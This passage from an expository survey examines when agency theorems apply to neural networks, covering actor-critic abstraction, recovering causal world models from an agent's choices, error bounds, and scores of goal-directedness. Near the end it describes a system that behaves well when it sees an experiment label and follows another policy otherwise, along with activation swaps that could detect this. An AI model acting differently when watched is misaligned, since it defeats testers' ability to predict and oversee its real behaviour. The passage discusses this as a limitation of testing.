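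Trained networks show some of the same tendency. Actors and critics often share their early layers, and Garcin and colleagues compared this arrangement with fully separate networks. In one set of games, separate actors had 96 per cent less information in their features about how one moment leads to the next, while separate critics had more than four times as much. A tester who looks for predicted consequences might therefore find them in the critic, which has no part in the final choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an actor and a critic that share layers may favour different features. Constructive abstraction would also require dividing the shared activations into separate groups for the actor and the critic, which may be hard.

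The reverse combination is also possible. A frozen recommender might estimate clicks for each post and always choose the post with the higher estimate, even though its estimates were accurate only for last year's users. It would still compute a best response to its estimates, but the posts it chose would no longer be a best response to its current users.

Designers need the claim about training if they want to know whether a reward will favour recommenders that change people's opinions, and the actor-critic abstraction helps them choose the right diagram. That claim is not enough if they want to know what a finished recommender will do with users unlike those in training. Jørgensen and colleagues also leave out the learning process. Their models describe only the policies agents settle on, and some methods for training several agents cycle without settling. A model that joined weights, policies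 and collective agents would need variables that exactly determine one another. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) argue in *Factored Space Models* that ordinary causal graphs handle such variables poorly.

The two claims are closest in networks that learn while their weights are frozen, like the bandit players. When a lever's payout rate changes between episodes, the network changes its choices by updating its memory. If the model includes the whole history of pulls as an input, the policy is one fixed function that never responds to the change in payout rate. If the model treats each episode as a single unit, the policy changes between episodes in response, and the network can count as a non-trivial agent. This adaptation takes place in the activations, where interchange interventions can test it.

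## Recovering an agent's world model from its behaviour

The description of the actor and critic as one agent used only their policies, and many theorems need no other information about the agent. For example, whether a control incentive exists depends on the environment, the utility and which policies are optimal. Two recommenders that show the same post in every situation have the same effects on users and earn the same clicks, even if they choose the post in different ways. On this *as-if view*, a theorem applies to any system that behaves as the theorem's agent model predicts, so a tester can check the applicability claim without looking inside the network.

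The view also has practical advantages. The tester needs no alignment map, which removes the risk that the map itself supplies the algorithm, as it did for networks with random weights. The test works on any architecture, including models whose weights are private, and a network doesn't fail because it stores its estimates in superposition. But the tester still needs a way to infer the parts of an agent model from observed choices.

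### Systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy to a change in the effects of its actions. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. Because of some ice, it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

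0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left gets it with probability 0.30. An experimenter can now change the ice, the cheese or both:

| Mouse ends up on the chosen side | Cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that always goes right is optimal in the top row but never adapts. Kenton and colleagues compare such cases to a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. A mouse that always goes to the side where the cheese is more likely to be adapts when the cheese moves, but makes the wrong choice in both rows where the ice has changed. Only experiments that vary both the cheese's likely location and the ice can show that a mouse takes both into account.

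The mouse also has to learn about each change, for instance through repeated trials. Under suitable assumptions, an algorithm can work out from such experiments which variables are decisions and which are the utilities they serve. Researchers can therefore test their choice of diagram, which they often just assume.

### Reading probabilities from a change of treatment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that the choices of an agent that adapts well determine an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure how well it adapts by its *regret*, the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The experimenter knows the utility function and tells the agent which intervention is in force.

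*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable decides which treatment works, and the experimenter controls how often the variable takes each value. An optimal agent switches treatments at the point where both have the same expected utility, which gives the experimenter an equation to solve for an unknown quantity.

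Here is a version with numbers that follows the theorem's proof. Treatment A cures only patients with type A of an illness, treatment B cures only those with type B, and each cure is worth 1. An unknown share p of the patients in a ward have type A. The experimenter draws each patient from the ward with probability q and otherwise makes sure that the patient has type B. Treatment A then cures a share pq of all patients, and treatment B cures 1 − pq. The two are equal when pq = ½. If the agent switches from B to A when q reaches 0.625, then

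p = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

The experimenter has learned how common type A is in the ward without examining a single patient there.

The experimenter's estimate is less exact when the agent is imperfect. If the agent's regret is at most δ, it may switch at any point where the two cure rates differ by no more than δ, so the estimate can fall anywhere between p/(1 + δ) and p/(1 − δ).

| Largest regret, δ | Range of the estimate when p = 0.8 |
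|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 0.60 or more | the agent may never switch |

The general theorem has the same form. Every probability in the recovered model is within γ(δ) of the true one, where γ(0) = 0 and γ(δ) grows in proportion to δ for small δ.

Repeating the procedure also recovers the causal graph. To find out whether disease X causes disease Y, the experimenter removes X from every patient, uses the agent's choices to work out how common Y is, and then does the same with X present in everyone. If the two rates differ, X affects Y. An imperfect agent gives only a range for each rate, and the experimenter draws an arrow only if the ranges don't overlap, so the graph may miss weak arrows but contains no false ones.

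Richens and Everitt simulated 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. The procedure still found the right direction of cause and effect in about 90 per cent of the environments when the agent's regret could be as large as 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between its two options.

The theorem requires the agent to have low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, which is a strong condition. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect any of the variables that feed into its utility. A recommender whose posts change opinions breaks this assumption. The assumption excludes every path from a decision through another variable to the utility, so no agent that the theorem covers can have the control incentive described at the start. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because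 they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proof.

### Agents that pursue long goals

A later theorem, proved by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*, does cover agents whose actions change their environment. They vary the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. A goal can chain up to n subgoals, and for every goal the agent's chance of success is assumed to be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

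To find out how often an action leads to an outcome, the experimenter offers the agent a choice of two goals. The agent takes the action n times under either goal, and aims to get the outcome either at most r times or more than r times. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and n is 10. When r is 6, "more than 6" succeeds 65 per cent of the time, so an optimal agent chooses that goal. When r is 7, "at most 7" succeeds 62 per cent of the time, so the agent switches. A switch at 7 implies that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and a larger n would narrow the range.

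For imperfect agents, the error in an estimate of a probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, this error is about 0.11 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.001, it is about 0.007, nearly seven times P. An agent can therefore do well on these goals even if its world model contains almost no information about rare events, which may matter most for safety. Unlike γ(δ), this error doesn't go to zero as the regret does unless the goals also get longer.

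If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices of goal reveal nothing about these probabilities, even if it is optimal. It needs to know which action is likeliest to work, but not how likely. (The treatment example involved a single decision too, but there the experimenter could vary the environment.)

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that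 goals made of two different subgoals are enough.

These results are stronger than older as-if theorems such as Leonard Savage's, which show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under some beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility even to a random policy. Their theorem recovers probabilities that are true of the environment, which a random policy would not reveal.

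However, they recover information in the policy without showing that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table with the right entries would yield the same world model. This is acceptable on the as-if view, but it isn't enough to support a theorem that assumes the agent predicts outcomes before choosing.

Richens and colleagues also object to tests that examine a network's internals. Researchers often conclude that a network has a world model because its behaviour changes consistently when they intervene on its representation of the world. Richens and colleagues argue that assuming this consistency is close to assuming a causal world model from the start, so the researchers' argument risks being circular. This criticism would be fair if the researchers took the consistency for granted, but an interchange intervention tests for it, and networks can fail the test.

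### How much error a theorem can tolerate

No trained network will be perfectly optimal, so a theorem about optimal agents is useful only if an approximate version holds for nearly optimal ones. The result on interventions has such a version. If the agent's regret is at most δ, the recovered model is accurate to within γ(δ) instead of exact, and γ(δ) is small when δ is small.

Small errors in an agent's estimates can reverse other conclusions. Suppose an apolitical post gets 3.00 clicks on average and a political one gets 2.98. A recommender that maximises clicks never shows the political post. A second recommender works the same way, but its estimates can be wrong by up to 0.02. If it rates the apolitical post at 2.98 and the political one at 3.00, it always shows the political post. Both recommenders get nearly the maximum number of clicks, since the second loses only 0.02 per user, but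 the conclusion that the recommender never shows political posts holds only for the first.

If each estimate is wrong by at most ε, the choice is guaranteed to stay the same only if the gap between the two options is larger than 2ε. Here the gap is 0.02 and 2ε is 0.04. If the political post got 2.50 clicks, the same errors would not change the choice. A theorem about which action an agent takes should therefore assume such a margin, so that testers know how accurate the network has to be.

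The theorem about control incentives has a similar weakness, because an arrow in a diagram is either there or not. Suppose someone extended Richens and Everitt's procedure to recommenders that change opinions. If the recommender were imperfect, the procedure might miss a weak arrow from opinion to clicks, and the resulting diagram would rule out an incentive that exists. That incentive would also be weak, but it would be enough to decide between two nearly tied posts.

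Measuring δ is also a problem, because the theorem requires a bound on regret under every intervention, while random tests can bound only the failure rate on cases like those sampled.

### Scoring how goal-directed a system is

Kenton and colleagues' definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a matter of degree, based on Dennett's intentional stance. They consider agents of every level of competence at a given goal, each as random as its competence allows. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these predicts the system's actions than guessing does:

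score = average log(probability the best-fitting agent gives the action) − log(1 / number of actions).

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting agent also does so 80 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, its average is −0.50, guessing gives −0.69, and the score is 0.19. The same formula gives these scores for other mice:

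| Moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The bottom row is correct. A mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it, and MacDermott and colleagues count the two as equally goal-directed, though they mention that one could give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score instead.

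Multiplying the utility by a constant leaves the score unchanged, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Jørgensen and colleagues found that everything counts as an agent under a constant utility, but a constant utility also scores zero, because it predicts behaviour no better than guessing. When nobody knows the goal, as with a recommender that may be influencing its users' preferences in some unknown way, MacDermott and colleagues take the best score over a class of utilities. The class has to be limited, because if it includes a utility for being on the left, a mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score.

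A low score could also reflect a lack of ability. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method for language models, proposed by Everitt and others in 2025, that tries to account for this. The method measures a model's abilities in controlled settings, works out the best performance those abilities allow, and compares that with the model's actual performance. For example, if a model can complete each of three steps 90 per cent of the time, it should complete all three about 73 per cent of the time. A much lower rate would suggest that it isn't making full use of its abilities.

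Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their best argument is that behaviour doesn't settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its behaviour is consistent with all three. They also argue that the calculations become intractable once agents respond to one another, as when two mice compete for the cheese and each has to guess what the other will do.

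They are just as sceptical about finding goals inside a system, because different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned, but it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside, since the classifier never ran the networks or intervened on them. Their example of a mouse is harder to answer. The mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case nothing inside it would represent cheese.

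They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and a formal model, not a property of the system itself. This is less of a problem for applying a theorem than it may seem, because claiming that a theorem applies to a system already means claiming that the system fits the theorem's particular formal model. The problem of fine distinctions remains, because "cheese" and "something yellow" predict different behaviour when the grid contains a lemon.

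### Where watching from outside falls short

The theorems about world models assume low regret across all the relevant interventions or goals, but a tester can try only some of them. In training, some game-playing networks seemed to seek the coin, but when the coin was moved, they ran to the end of the level instead. Tests of a network's internals also cover a limited set of inputs, but they can provide evidence that its choices do not. For example, if swapping the part of the network that represents the coin's position had no effect on where it went, that would have been a sign, before anyone moved the coin, that the network might not be seeking it.

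A system might also behave differently when someone is testing it. In the treatment example, the agent learns which intervention is in force, which labels each case as an experiment. An agent could choose well when it saw such a label and follow another policy otherwise. The experimenter would then recover an accurate model that was little help in predicting what the agent does without a label. Someone with access to the network could look for activations that differ between labelled and unlabelled cases and swap them. If the choice of treatment changed for the same patient, the label would be affecting the choice. But the search can easily find the wrong activations, as in the carried-digit example.

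The hardest problem for the as-if view is that many combinations of beliefs and utility lead to the same choices. The ward calculation assumed that all cures are worth the same. If the agent instead values curing type A twice as much as curing type B, it is indifferent when 2pq = 1 − pq, so a switch at q = 0.625 implies that p is 0.53, not 0.8. The two agents differ in their beliefs about the ward and in how they value cures, yet they switch at the same point. According to Levine, recovering both the goal and the world model from behaviour requires further assumptions.

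More experiments can help. If the experimenter sets the share of type A directly and the agent believes the figure, the agent that values all cures equally switches at one half and the other at one third. Richens and colleagues note that researchers can fully determine a reward function only if they know the optimal policy in several environments. But people's opinions are harder to set to chosen values than the share of patients with an illness, and the experimenter may not know whether the agent believes what it hears.

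The experimenter could also ask the agent what percentage of patients in the ward have type A. An answer of 80 per cent would suggest that it values all cures equally, but only if it uses the same estimate to choose a treatment. The answer and the choice could come from different parts of the network. To test this, the experimenter could replace the activations that produce the answer with those from a ward where type A is rare, and see whether the treatment changes too.
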